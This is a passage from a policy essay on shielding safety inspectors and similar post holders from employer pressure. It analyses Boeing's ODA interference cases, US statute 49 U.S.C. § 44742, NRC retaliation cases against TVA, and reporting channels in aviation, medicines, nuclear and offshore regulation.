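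SPEEA says Boeing refused to change the appraisals. One engineer left the company, and the other filed a complaint through Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system. Because the complaint alleged interference with ODA work, Boeing had to report it to the FAA. Company officials then told the engineer that the facts did not meet the legal definition of interference or retaliation, and closed the case. The union asked for the report to pursue the engineer's appeal. When Boeing refused, the union filed its charge with the National Labor Relations Board.

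Boeing said the allegations were unsubstantiated and that it encourages employees to speak up (Rogelberg, 2024, *Boeing changes its tune on whistleblowers after retaliation allegations and deaths*). The detailed account comes from the union, which was in a dispute with the company, and the manager's alleged admission most needs independent confirmation. A rule requiring appraisers to record every comment they receive about a post holder would have made that claim much easier to check.

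### What had changed by 2026

In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and promised to track each one. Most public information about progress comes from Boeing. Its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) describes the first full year in which ODA unit members reported to functional engineering leaders, who run an engineering discipline rather than an aircraft programme. Boeing also stopped assigning Speak Up reports to the filer's direct manager.

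Boeing also changed the reporting line of its chief aerospace safety officer. The post had reported to the chief engineer, but when Don Ruhmann took it in 2025, Boeing announced that he would report directly to the chief executive (AviTrader, 2025). Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2022* (2022) describes the ODA ombudsperson, a neutral adviser for unit members, as reporting to the safety officer, whereas the 2025 report describes the ombudsperson reporting regularly to the board's safety committee.

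These changes address several of the panel's criticisms, but in describing the new structure Boeing does not explain who sets a unit member's pay or redundancy ranking, or whether a programme manager can still influence them. The panel had singled out pay and redundancy ranking as the routes to retaliation.

The union contracts show roughly how much a manager can affect an engineer's pay. SPEEA members ratified new four-year contracts on 1 October 2026 (KIRO 7, *SPEEA members approve Boeing contracts with 10% raises after rejecting earlier offer*, 2026). Boeing (2026) explained before the vote that in each year from 2028 to 2030, managers will share out a pool worth 6% of wages, with every employee getting a rise of at least 4%. If an engineer on $150,000 gets the minimum each year while a colleague on the same salary gets 6%, the colleague will earn about $9,900 a year more after three rises.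 The guaranteed minimum limits the loss, but many people would still hesitate to refuse if doing so could cost them that much.

Redundancy rankings give managers a stronger way to retaliate. Boeing managers give each employee a yearly retention rating, which determines the general order of layoffs. Between 18% and 22% of employees must be placed in the lowest of three categories, according to McConnell's *Understanding Retention Ratings*, a presentation for SPEEA members. In a group of 50 engineers, about ten must be in the lowest category even if all 50 are good. A manager can therefore punish an engineer for a refusal by ranking about 40 colleagues higher, without having to claim that the engineer performed badly.

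The 2026 contracts kept the three categories. SPEEA's *Prof & Tech Negotiations* describes an appeal, separate from the ordinary grievance process, for employees whose rating has dropped. Two Boeing representatives and one union representative decide the appeal by majority vote, so Boeing's representatives can reject any appeal if they vote together.

According to SPEEA's *2026 Prof and Tech Contract Summary* (2026), members rejected an earlier offer that would have set up a joint committee where they could raise safety issues without fear of reprisal. The offer would also have linked appraisals more closely to pay rises. The draft text, Boeing's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026), let employees with the lowest appraisal score appeal within the company but not to an independent arbitrator. Unless someone independent controlled the appraisal, linking it more closely to pay could do a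 unit member more harm than a safety committee could undo.

### Choices for a drafter

The appraiser should have no output, delivery or revenue target and should understand the work well enough to recognise a bad refusal. In a large company, this can be the head of the safety or quality function. Production managers will sometimes have fair criticisms, for example that an inspector takes two weeks to answer a simple question. The rule should let them comment in writing, with a copy to the post holder, and forbid any other contribution to the appraisal. It should also let the appraiser criticise how a post holder reached a decision, but not count refusals.

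Pay needs its own rule, because a company can give someone a good appraisal and a poor raise. The simplest protection is a published scale on which post holders advance with experience and qualifications. A scale makes it harder to reward the best people, and a company short of inspectors may need to pay above it to keep them. If managers have discretion, the safety function should control the pool for raises and bonuses, and no part of a post holder's bonus should depend on deliveries. Every year, the company should also compare the raises of post holders who refused with those of similar colleagues, and give the results to the regulator. With only a few post holders, the comparison will prove little, but it gives managers a reason to be careful.

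The drafter should keep production managers out of the ranking for redundancy. One option is for the head of the safety function to rank post holders only against each other. This prevents a manager from dismissing an awkward inspector to keep a popular designer, but the person ranked last may still be whoever refused most recently. A stronger rule would require a person outside the company's management to approve the selection of any post holder who had refused a release in the past two years. This would take honest employers some time, and a few post holders might refuse something to protect their jobs, so the reviewer would have to check whether the refusal had a genuine safety basis.

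Control of the budget matters even when nobody threatens the post holder. If production pays for laboratory tests, overtime and deputies, it can leave the safety function too short of staff to check properly, then complain that refusals take too long. The head of the function should propose the budget directly to the chief executive or the board, and anyone who cuts it should have to record the reason. The shipping code's requirement for adequate resources is a useful start, but it lets the company decide what is adequate.

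Many companies also give the head of safety a "dotted line" to the board, meaning a right to report to it while someone else remains the boss. This is not enough by itself, because the boss still decides on pay, staff and promotion, and a safety head who complains to the board has to keep working with the boss afterwards. The boss also sees the safety head every week, while a board committee may hear from them four times a year.

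The reporting line becomes much stronger if the committee must approve the safety head's appointment, pay, appraisal and removal, and meets the safety head without executives present. Directors still depend on management for much of their information, and they too may want the product released. A board committee also cannot appraise 1,000 unit members, but it can protect the safety head, who can then protect them at less personal risk.

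In a company of 15 people, everyone may have to report to the chief executive. A separate reporting line would then exist in name only, so the drafter should fix the post holder's pay and notice terms by contract and require someone outside the company to approve any change that leaves the post holder worse off.

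## Forbidding pressure and penalising the employer who applies it

A separate reporting line does not stop a production manager from asking an inspector to sign off an aircraft, even if the manager has no say over the inspector's pay. The law therefore also needs to make the pressure itself an offence, whether or not the inspector gives in. If only successful pressure were an offence, an inspector who refused to sign would have no offence to report, and one who gave in would have to admit to a bad signature to complain.

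American aviation law comes closest to such a rule. In December 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress made it unlawful for certain managers to interfere with the work of ODA unit members (49 U.S.C. § 44742).

### Section 44742, clause by clause

Clause (a) of the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* requires the FAA to "continuously seek to eliminate or minimize interference" by the companies that hold these authorisations. The clause sets no deadline or measure, so it would be hard to show that the FAA had failed to comply.

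The prohibition in clause (b) applies only to a "supervisory employee" at a company that manufactures transport category airplanes, which include airliners and most business jets. The offender need not be the unit member's own supervisor. The clause does not cover others who might want a signature, such as a colleague with no supervisory duties or an airline's representative waiting to collect the aircraft. It also does not cover managers at a company that makes only engines, even if the company has its own ODA unit.

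Under clause (d), interference requires "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment, beratement or threats. A reasonable person must also conclude that the manager intended to influence the unit member's work improperly. The definition applies whether or not the member gave in.

The second part covers other duties or activities that conflict with the member's work for the FAA. It does not mention intent or bad behaviour, so a supervisor who gives a member a design deadline for the same afternoon as a four-hour inspection could be interfering, even if the supervisor was polite and had forgotten the inspection.

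Clause (c) requires a unit member to report any interference promptly to an office the company designates. That office must investigate and send the FAA the reported instances, its findings, any action the company took and any mitigating factors. The FAA therefore learns of the incident, but it may read the employer's account first. The person under pressure has to start this process, which may mean accusing a senior manager in writing and then going back to work with them.

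Under the general penalty provision to which section 44742 refers, an individual manager faces a civil penalty of up to $1,100 per violation before adjustment for inflation, far below the ceiling for a large company. Few vice presidents would give up a delivery to avoid a fine of that size, though many would worry about an FAA finding against them by name.

The FAA also keeps its other powers against individuals and companies. This matters because an older FAA regulation, 14 CFR 183.57, makes the company responsible for ensuring that neither conflicting duties nor other interference affects unit members' work. The interference need not be blatant, so a company can be in breach even when none of its managers has committed the personal offence.

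### A quiet remark about the delivery date

Suppose an inspector finds a fault on Tuesday, and that afternoon the director of deliveries stops by and says, "The customer's pilots arrive on Thursday. I know you'll do the right thing." The inspector will probably understand this as a request to sign. But the director has not threatened or berated anyone, and can reasonably say that inspectors need to know the schedule, so the remark would almost certainly not be "blatant or egregious".

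Small changes in what the manager does could change the result:

| What the manager does | Likely result under section 44742 |
|---|---|
| Mentions the delivery date before the inspection | No interference |
| Repeats the date three times after the inspector has found a fault | Doubtful, because the behaviour is improper but not obviously blatant |
| Offers to find an inspector who works faster | Probably interference, as a threat |
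| Gives the inspector another urgent task during the inspection | Possibly interference, as a conflicting duty |
| Says nothing, then asks for a low appraisal | Probably outside the definition, unless the inspector learns of it and it affects later inspections |

A high threshold makes sense because a personal offence should be clear enough for managers to know when they are committing it. The expert panel on Boeing also found that some people had mistaken heated technical arguments for interference, and a rule against any mention of the schedule could make them even more reluctant to talk. But experienced managers rarely need to shout, and under this definition they can learn which words to avoid and go on applying the same pressure. Boeing has also used the definition internally, closing the complaint of one of the two SPEEA engineers on the ground that the facts did not meet it.

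A drafter can keep the high threshold for fining individuals and set a lower one for the company. A rule limiting contact would help more. Once a post holder has refused, anyone from production who wants to discuss the delivery date would have to do so in writing, through the head of the safety function. Engineers could still talk freely about the fault. The director's visit on Tuesday would then breach the procedure whatever its tone, and the regulator would only have to prove that the conversation took place.

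### The Boeing penalties

The FAA's two notices of August 2020 sought a total of $1.25 million from the company for events that predated section 44742. The first notice sought $1,066,665 for the unapproved reporting structure in South Carolina and for pressure on unit members between September 2018 and May 2019. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA's letter attributed the pressure to at least four managers, including the factory's vice president of 787 operations, the director of jet deliveries and a senior quality manager. The quality manager's inclusion suggests that people outside production can also press for a signature.

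In the second notice, the FAA sought $184,522 over an inspection of a 787-9 on 26 February 2020, when Boeing allegedly also failed to follow its quality control processes. The unapproved reporting structure had ended seven months earlier, so correcting it had not been enough to prevent a further allegation of pressure. The FAA sought both penalties even though the unit members had not given in to the pressure.

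Boeing said it had reported and investigated the allegations, disclosed them to the FAA and taken corrective action. A regulator that relies on such disclosures has to set its fines carefully, because companies that are reliably penalised for honest reporting will be tempted to classify fewer incidents as interference. Reducing the fine for prompt disclosure, and raising it steeply for concealment, would weaken that temptation.

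The FAA dropped the retaliation allegation, which cut the first penalty by about 3%, and Boeing settled both cases for $1.21 million in February 2021. Boeing accepted that the alleged violations would form part of its record. Under the FAA agreement, such a record can raise a later penalty to the top of the normal range or above it, and can justify suspending a certificate if earlier fines have not deterred violations.

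On the day it announced the settlement, the FAA also assessed $5.4 million in deferred penalties against Boeing under a 2015 agreement. Boeing had paid $12 million at the start of that agreement and accepted further penalties, with no right of appeal, if it missed its targets for improving compliance. A drafter could use the same method to penalise pressure on safety staff. After a first offence, the company would agree to a much larger penalty, due if it offended again within five years.

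Boeing paid the full $3,139,319 fine from the 2025 case in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September, when the FAA confirmed it to a news agency, according to Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal had called the fine inadequate and said Boeing could absorb such sums as "the cost of doing business". The FAA said it had used its maximum statutory authority, which suggests that the fine was limited by the law Congress had written rather than by the agency's leniency.

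Neither the 2021 settlement nor the 2025 announcement mentions a fine on an individual. In the 2025 case, the FAA did not say whether the employee who pressed for the signature was a supervisor. If the employee was not a supervisor, the personal offence in section 44742 would not apply.

### The fines and the price of an airliner

Airlines usually pay more than half the price of an aircraft on delivery. Actual prices are confidential, but suppose an airline agreed to pay $50 million for a 737 MAX and owes 60% of it, or $30 million, on delivery. The whole 2025 fine would equal about 10% of that payment, and the 2021 settlement about 4%.

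These percentages can mislead because a refusal normally postpones the payment rather than cancelling it. At an interest rate of 6% a year, waiting a week for $30 million costs about $35,000. Waiting would have been much cheaper than the 2025 fine if the entire fine had been for one signature and Boeing had known it would be caught. But the fine also covered other violations, and a manager who pressures an inspector does not expect to be caught every time.

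The $184,522 penalty allows a closer comparison because it concerned one aircraft, a 787-9. If the customer owed $80 million on delivery, each day's delay would cost about $13,000 in interest, so the penalty would equal about two weeks' interest. If the chance of a penalty were one in ten, the expected penalty would equal about a day and a half's interest. On those assumptions, a manager who thought an inspector's refusal would delay the aircraft by a week could expect to save the company money by pressing the inspector.

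The calculation leaves out some costs of delay, such as storage and compensation to the airline, which make pressure more tempting. It also leaves out the cost of a crash and the regulator's power to restrict production or take back the work it has delegated. Either action can cost far more than a fine. After the door plug accident, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month until October 2025 (Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*). If the limit held back four aircraft a month, it postponed $120 million in monthly delivery payments at the price assumed above.

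Boeing also lost part of its delegation. The FAA stopped letting it issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 (FAA, 2026). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks, and Boeing regained the authority to issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the progress behind that decision as crucial to raising production and deliveries.

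But the FAA took those powers away because of the crashes and production quality, not because managers had pressed inspectors. In the 2021 settlement, Boeing agreed that it had to prevent interference to stay qualified for the delegation. The FAA still renewed the delegation for three years in May 2025, after the 737 MAX incident and four months before it proposed the fine. A manager would have little reason to believe that the FAA might withdraw the delegation over one more incident.

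Full withdrawal would also be hard on the regulator, which would need its own inspectors to do the work. A smaller sanction would be easier to use. If a manager was proven to have pressured staff on a production line, the FAA could issue the certificates for that line itself for 30 days and charge Boeing for the inspectors' time. Boeing would then lose control of the schedule the manager was trying to protect.

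### Penalties for retaliation in nuclear power

Nuclear law mainly regulates how employers treat workers who have spoken up or refused. The NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.7 prohibits plant operators and their contractors from discriminating against employees for protected activities, which include reporting violations and refusing to take part in unlawful practices. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) explains that agency staff must show that an employee engaged in a protected activity and that the employer took adverse action because of it. Employees claim compensation in a separate proceeding.

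The NRC can fine the company, issue a notice of violation to a manager and bar someone from licensed nuclear work. A five-year ban would worry an executive more than the small personal fine in aviation. But the NRC has to prove why the employer acted, and the employer has often documented many other reasons.

The NRC can also act when it suspects a "chilled work environment", its term for a workplace where employees are less likely to report safety issues "for fear of reprisal". It can write to the plant's operator and ask what the operator will do about the problem. Such a letter carries no fine, but the NRC can send one without proving that a particular manager punished a particular worker. In March 2016 it sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, about the operations department at the TVA's Watts Bar plant in Tennessee.

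In November 2015, Watts Bar's control room staff went ahead with a reactor startup despite uncertainty and "allowed production to override safety", according to the NRC's *2020 Reactor Actions*. In November 2020 the agency proposed penalties of $903,471 for violations connected with the startup, including inaccurate information that an employee had given investigators. In July 2021 it dropped its finding that some of the violations were wilful, which removed the penalties attached to them. The violations concerned the staff's actions, not any pressure that might have led to them, whereas at Boeing the FAA penalised alleged pressure that had failed.

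### The Tennessee Valley Authority cases

The NRC has repeatedly accused TVA of retaliation, but its penalties have not held up well. In 1996 TVA did not select Gary Fiser, who had raised safety concerns, as chemistry programme manager at its Sequoyah plant. The NRC (2000) proposed a $110,000 fine and sent notices of violation to two managers. In 2003 a licensing board, the panel that hears challenges to NRC enforcement, upheld the finding of retaliation against Fiser but cut the fine to $44,000. One reason was that TVA appeared to have significant performance-based reasons for choosing someone else.

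The Commission's 2004 decision partly supported each side. The Commission ruled that some of Fiser's activities were not protected and told the board to reconsider whether retaliation had contributed to the outcome. But it also criticised the board for reducing the fine without weighing the involvement of managers above the first level or the hostile environment for whistleblowers that the board had found. The case went back for another decision eight years after the disputed appointment. It was the first case in which the NRC had fully adjudicated a contested fine for whistleblower retaliation.

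A case at TVA's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was closer to the situation of a safety post holder. A quality assurance contractor accused his manager of being "too close to the line organization" to do the job independently. According to the NRC, TVA apparently ended the contractor's engagement in June 2005 partly because he had raised a safety concern. The NRC and TVA settled the matter after mediation in December 2009. Mediation can produce useful reforms, such as training or an outside review of a plant's culture, but the NRC may give up a fine in return. It did so in 2020 after a military research institute apparently suspended an employee for two days for protected activities.

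TVA's largest case began in March 2018, when its director of corporate nuclear licensing complained that several employees were harassing and undermining her. Two of them had raised concerns about a chilled work environment. TVA's lawyers investigated and upheld the complaint against one, who worked at Sequoyah. TVA put him on paid leave for 83 days before he resigned for another job. In January 2019, TVA dismissed the other, who worked for the director, after an internal review board considered whether the dismissal was retaliatory and approved it.

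NRC staff concluded that TVA had punished both employees for raising concerns. In August 2020 the staff proposed a fine of $606,942, barred a former vice president from licensed work for five years and issued a notice of violation to the director. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, noted that this was the NRC's largest penalty against TVA, according to Utility Dive. TVA replied that it had acted to stop inappropriate behaviour and maintain a respectful workplace.

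The ban had taken effect before the vice president could have a hearing. A licensing board found no evidence for the staff's inference that the lawyers and the internal review had been a cover for retaliation. The Commission agreed in January 2021, and a week later the staff withdrew the ban and the notice to the director but kept the fine against TVA.

On 3 November 2021 another licensing board rejected most of the remaining case. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2021), the judges held that section 50.7 covers only an adverse change in the terms and conditions of employment. A complaint about a worker, the investigation that followed and leave on full pay did not qualify. The judges contrasted section 50.7 with the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, which expressly protects workers from threats and harassment.

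The board left the dismissal for a hearing, although it said the staff had so far produced "scant evidence" of retaliation. Five days later, the NRC withdrew every violation and the whole fine, as its *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021) records, and the hearing never took place.

This board's interpretation does not bind later boards, but it points to a serious gap in protection for safety post holders. An employer who wants a signature may only need to put the person who refused it on fully paid leave for a few days, which costs little, and have another authorised person sign. Drafters should therefore list paid leave, reassignment and removal from a particular decision as adverse actions when they follow a refusal. The employer could still suspend a post holder for serious misconduct, but would have to tell the regulator why, and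 the original refusal would stand until someone had answered it in writing.

### Medicines and offshore work

Medicines law offers less protection against pressure. The EU's basic directive allows countries to suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for failing in their duties, but it has no sanction for a manager who demanded the signature. The EU manufacturing guide does make senior management responsible for an effective, adequately resourced quality system. An inspector who learned of pressure could treat it as a failure of that system, and the regulator could then restrict the manufacturer's licence.

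In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration often cites manufacturers because their quality units have not exercised their authority properly. Under the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *United States v. Park*, a court can also convict an executive who had the power to prevent a violation of drug law, even without proof that the executive knew about it. But there must first be a violation, such as the sale of an adulterated drug. An executive who unsuccessfully presses the head of quality to release a bad batch has not committed that offence. The GlaxoSmithKline subsidiary's guilty plea likewise concerned adulterated drugs, not the dismissal of Cheryl Eckard.

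BSEE, the US offshore regulator, can fine companies that break its safety management rules, so it could in principle fine an operator for punishing someone who stopped a job. Those rules are less useful against a supervisor who keeps asking a worker to change their mind. In Norway, employers must ensure that safety representatives do not lose pay or suffer worse working conditions because of their role. This rule also addresses the consequences of a refusal more than the pressure before it. No medicines or offshore regulator appears to have fined a company only for pressuring a post holder who then refused.

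Ships' masters have a broader protection that offshore law could borrow. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company or anyone else from preventing or restricting a master from taking a decision that the master professionally judges necessary for safety. The ban covers customers and other outsiders, whom section 44742 omits, and the conduct need not be blatant. The penalty depends on the law of the country where the ship is registered. However, a charterer who telephones the master six times in a night may not have prevented or restricted anything if the master ignores the calls, so a drafter who adapted the wording should also prohibit attempts.

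## Giving the post holder a direct line to the regulator

A ban on pressuring the post holder does little if the regulator never hears about the pressure or hears only the employer's version. A direct line lets the post holder reach the regulator without going through the managers who want the release. Creating one requires three rules: permission for the post holder to contact the regulator, a duty to do so, and a duty on the regulator to respond. Legislators often enact only one or two of these.

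If the law permits an inspector to call the regulator, the employer cannot forbid it, but the inspector still has to choose to call, and colleagues may see that choice as a betrayal. A legal duty to call lets the inspector tell an angry manager that there was no alternative, but an inspector who stays quiet then risks discipline. Neither rule helps much if the regulator does nothing with the report, because the employer may then know both that the inspector called and that the call had no effect.

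| Who reports | Permission | Duty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODA unit member (US) | Yes, by statute | To report interference | About 120 days under the FAA's 2024 policy |
| Certifying staff (EU) | Yes | To report serious safety events within 72 hours, usually through the employer | The employer must follow up, and the authority monitors this |
| Qualified Person (EU) | Yes | No general personal duty | Feedback within three months, or six in justified cases |
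| Nuclear worker (US) | Yes | Seldom a personal duty | A goal of six months for simpler concerns |
| Nuclear safety committee (UK) | Its records go to the regulator within 14 days | The company must report advice it means to reject | No deadline |
| Offshore worker (EU) | Yes, in confidence | No general personal duty | The authority must have a way to investigate |
| Offshore worker (US) | Yes | No general personal duty | The regulator investigates possible violations, with no deadline |

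### Aviation

Under the U.S. Code's *Organization designation authorizations*, neither the FAA nor the employer may prohibit an ODA unit member from communicating with FAA staff or seeking their advice. A company can describe the internal channels it prefers members to use, but the FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) required the company's manual to say that members could contact the agency directly "without restriction".

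At companies that make large airliners or their engines, the FAA must also assign advisers to the unit members who decide whether designs comply. The advisers explain FAA policy and keep in regular contact with the members, so calling one need not look like an accusation. But the advisers also monitor the members' performance, so a member who is unsure of a finding may hesitate to tell them.

Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new unit member at companies that design aircraft, engines or other aviation equipment. Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the agency 30 days to decide and forbids it to delegate the decision to the company. The FAA sends each successful candidate a letter, which gives them a relationship with the agency that does not depend on their manager. But the FAA can withdraw its approval at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. The member can appeal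 within the agency but not to a court, so the arrangement offers little protection against FAA managers who find a member difficult.

ODA members are required to report only interference, and they can report it to the FAA instead of the company's ODA administrator, according to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ); Airmen Certification (AC) Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) policy* (2026). A member who disagrees with the company about a design may call an adviser but does not have to.

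European law relies more on a duty to report. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, engineers who release aircraft to service must report certain serious safety events within 72 hours, normally through their employer's reporting system. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the aviation authority. The employer may not penalise anyone for what they reported, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. Each country must name a body to hear complaints about breaches of this rule. But the duty concerns events that endanger or could endanger an aircraft, so an engineer who finds a cracked part may have to report the crack, while the authority may never learn that a manager asked the engineer to sign anyway.

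### Medicines

EU medicines law places no general duty on a Qualified Person (QP) to tell the regulator when they refuse to release a batch. The manufacturer must report any defect that could lead to a recall or an abnormal restriction on supply. But a QP who refuses a faulty batch usually keeps it off the market, so the manufacturer may have nothing to report. The regulator may then learn of the dispute only if an inspector later finds it in the records.

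The Qualified Person (QP) can still call the regulator. Under the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive, an authority that receives a report should normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. That is too slow for a dispute about one batch, because another QP could certify it the next morning.

Companies that sell medicines in the EU must also have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, who oversees the monitoring of side effects. EU guidance makes this person the regulators' contact point, available 24 hours a day. Because calls to the regulator are part of the job, a single call does not make the person look disloyal. The company must also report any emerging safety issue that may need urgent action, and must do so within three working days of establishing it. Managers can still dispute whether the issue has been established,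 and regular contact with a regulator does not fully protect the post holder. Roche penalised the medicines safety manager in the Irish case for a disclosure to the regulator.

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, so a worker with a concern can speak to one on site. Any NRC employee can receive an allegation, the agency's term for an unproven claim that something is wrong. According to the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the employee must document it and should pass it to a coordinator within five days. The agency accepts nothing "off the record", so a quality inspector who asks only for an informal opinion may start a formal case.

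The coordinator convenes a review board, which can order an inspection or investigation, ask the plant's operator to look into the concern, refer it to another agency or decide that no action is necessary. NRC staff generally do not discuss the allegation with the operator until the board has met, but they can contact the operator at once if the danger is urgent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* gives a goal of six months for concerns that are not complex and do not involve wrongdoing or retaliation. The agency then tells the person who raised the concern what it concluded, and it updates anyone still waiting after six months.

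Within the NRC, only staff who need to know are given the name of a person who makes an allegation. A resident inspector who is not assigned to the case is told about the allegation but not the name. Inspectors write up an issue without mentioning that anyone complained about it. But the NRC can disclose a name in several circumstances, such as an urgent danger or a court order, and it always gives the employer the name of anyone who complains of retaliation, because it could not investigate otherwise. Confidentiality offers a post holder little protection, since managers already know about the refusal.

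British nuclear law takes a different approach, which does not depend on anyone contacting the regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches a standard condition to every nuclear site licence, requiring a safety committee of at least seven people. At least one must be independent, which rules out the company's employees, directors, contractors and consultants. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference and can object to any member, who must then leave.

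The committee can only advise, but the company must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If the company intends to reject any of the advice, even in part, it must notify ONR as soon as practicable and explain why. The company's decision triggers this notice, so the members do not have to accuse anyone or decide whether a disagreement is serious enough to report.

However, ONR defines "advice" narrowly, as points that, if ignored, could significantly harm nuclear safety or break a licence condition. The company need not report rejecting anything less serious, so whether it must report a rejection depends largely on how the minutes describe the point. The condition also does not require the company to wait for ONR's reply before going ahead, though ONR has other powers to stop work.

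The same trigger would suit a safety post. If the written refusal and the employer's answer had to reach the regulator before the release, the post holder would not need special courage to start the process. An employer that failed to send them would commit a simple, provable offence.

### Offshore oil and gas

After Deepwater Horizon, the EU adopted Directive 2013/30/EU on offshore safety. Article 22 requires each country's offshore authority to set up a confidential channel through which anyone can report safety concerns, and to investigate those reports while keeping the people who made them anonymous. Operators must tell their employees and contractors about the channel and mention it in training and notices. Opening the channel to everyone suits a large platform, where any of a hundred people might have noticed a corroded valve.

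The US rule, 30 CFR 250.1933, requires operators to include procedures for reporting unsafe conditions in their safety programmes and to post a notice explaining how to contact BSEE, the offshore regulator. Anyone may report a condition without knowing whether it breaks a rule. BSEE undertakes to investigate possible violations and to protect the person's identity as far as the law allows. But the investigation has no deadline, and the crew may settle a drilling dispute within the hour, so the power to stop work matters far more at that moment than being able to contact BSEE.

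### One report, from call to outcome

The FAA's 2024 policy on interference set out an unusually detailed timetable. The policy expired in September 2025. The FAA had intended to carry most of it into its next general order on delegation, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), which followed on 1 October.

Suppose a unit member at an aircraft manufacturer refuses to approve an aircraft, and a production director threatens to have the member replaced. The member reports the threat to the company's ODA administrator. Under the 2024 policy, the case could then run as follows:

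| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 (business days) | The company tells the FAA team that oversees it |
| 30 | The company finishes its investigation |
| 45 | The company sends the FAA its findings |
| 75 | The FAA team proposes to accept or reject them |
| 105 | A separate FAA review team agrees or disagrees |
| 120 | The FAA gives the company its answer |

The member could call the FAA instead, but the FAA team could then ask the company to investigate within 30 days of the request, so the company would still gather the evidence. The policy did not promise to keep the member's name from the company, and the company's initial report to the FAA had to describe who had done what.

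The best part of the design was the second FAA team, which had to check that the facts supported any finding that no interference had occurred. This made it harder for a company and the officials who dealt with it every week to close a case together. If the FAA rejected the company's findings, it had to give its reasons and either set out the company's next steps or ask for a meeting within 15 days.

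The timetable ended with an answer to the company. The policy did not require anyone to pass that answer on to the member, who might by then have spent four months working near the director. The FAA's expert panel had found the same weakness in Boeing's own systems, where employees did not consistently find out what had happened to their reports.

Anonymous reports carried less weight. Companies had to survey every unit member anonymously once a year about unreported interference. Two earlier versions of the policy required a full investigation if the answers revealed any. In 2024 the FAA called that requirement an error and removed it, so companies only had to evaluate the answers. A practical reason for the change is that incidents are hard to investigate without names or dates. But a member too frightened to sign a report could no longer count on the survey to start an investigation.

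The process examines only the director's behaviour. Nobody has to decide whether the aircraft complies, and the policy did not cover what should happen to the disputed approval in the meantime. The member could go on refusing, but the company could ask another member to look at the aircraft. If the customer owed $80 million on delivery, waiting 120 days would cost about $1.6 million in interest at 6% a year.

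A drafter should therefore let the regulator take four months to decide whether the director broke the law, but require it to decide within days whether the aircraft can be released. The refusal should stand until the regulator makes that second decision, as a safety representative's halt does in Norway. The regulator would need enough specialists on call to meet the shorter deadline. If it often missed that deadline, employers could fairly complain, and politicians would soon come under pressure to let a release go ahead by default.

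### When the regulator overrules or fails the post holder

A direct line is of little use if the person at the other end doesn't listen. FAA staff told the expert panel about agreements with Boeing in which FAA managers overruled both the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either. The panel did not say how many such cases there were or whether the managers had been wrong on the technical point. A regulator must be able to overrule a post holder who has misread a rule, but a manager who does so without speaking to the two parties who have studied the problem is more likely to make a mistake. The unit member also learns that the company has better access to the FAA than they do.

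The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding a disputed question, but the recommendation does not mention the unit member. A stronger rule would require the manager to hear from the member too and to send both sides a signed decision with reasons.

At a Senate hearing in April 2024, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, cited FAA engineer Michael Collins's account that the agency's management had overruled an engineer about the lithium-ion battery in the Boeing 787 (Cantwell, *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*, 2024). The FAA later grounded the 787 after fires involving those batteries.

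Regulators may also lack the expertise to settle a dispute. The panel found that experienced people were leaving the FAA as well as Boeing. Javier de Luis, a panel member and aerospace lecturer who lost his sister in one of the 737 MAX crashes, told the senators that the FAA could not hope to employ the world's experts on every new technology, but that it needed people who could talk to those experts and understand how their work affected safety. Without such people, an official who hears a unit member and a company's chief engineer disagree may believe whoever is more senior.

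George Galatis was a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. In 1992 he found that workers at the plant's oldest reactor routinely moved all its fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, although moving about a third was the normal case in the plant's safety analysis. They had also sometimes moved the fuel sooner after shutdown than the rules allowed, while it was still very hot. Galatis feared that the pool's cooling system might be unable to handle the heat if something else went wrong.

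Galatis argued his case inside the company for well over a year and then took it to the NRC. In August 1995 he and a campaign group petitioned the NRC to suspend the reactor's licence. By then the company had asked for a licence amendment that would permit the practice, and the NRC granted it in November. Time magazine, which put Galatis on its cover in March 1996, reported that NRC officials had known about the practice for about a decade without stopping it. Galatis told the magazine that he had suffered harassment and a lower appraisal.

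Changing the licence may have been safe, since a fresh analysis can show that an old limit was too strict. But the company had broken the limit for years before it asked for the change, and the NRC had let it. It would have looked to an engineer in Galatis's position as if the regulator had resolved his complaint by changing the rule he had tried to enforce.

The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, criticised the agency's oversight of the plant. The reactor shut down for refuelling in November 1995 and never ran again. Millstone's other two reactors closed in early 1996 as wider problems emerged, and stayed shut for more than two years. The NRC ordered the company to bring in an independent organisation to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. Galatis had always been free to call the NRC, but no official had a duty to answer him by a fixed date, so it took a public petition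 and a magazine cover to get a response.

### Whether a direct line discourages candour

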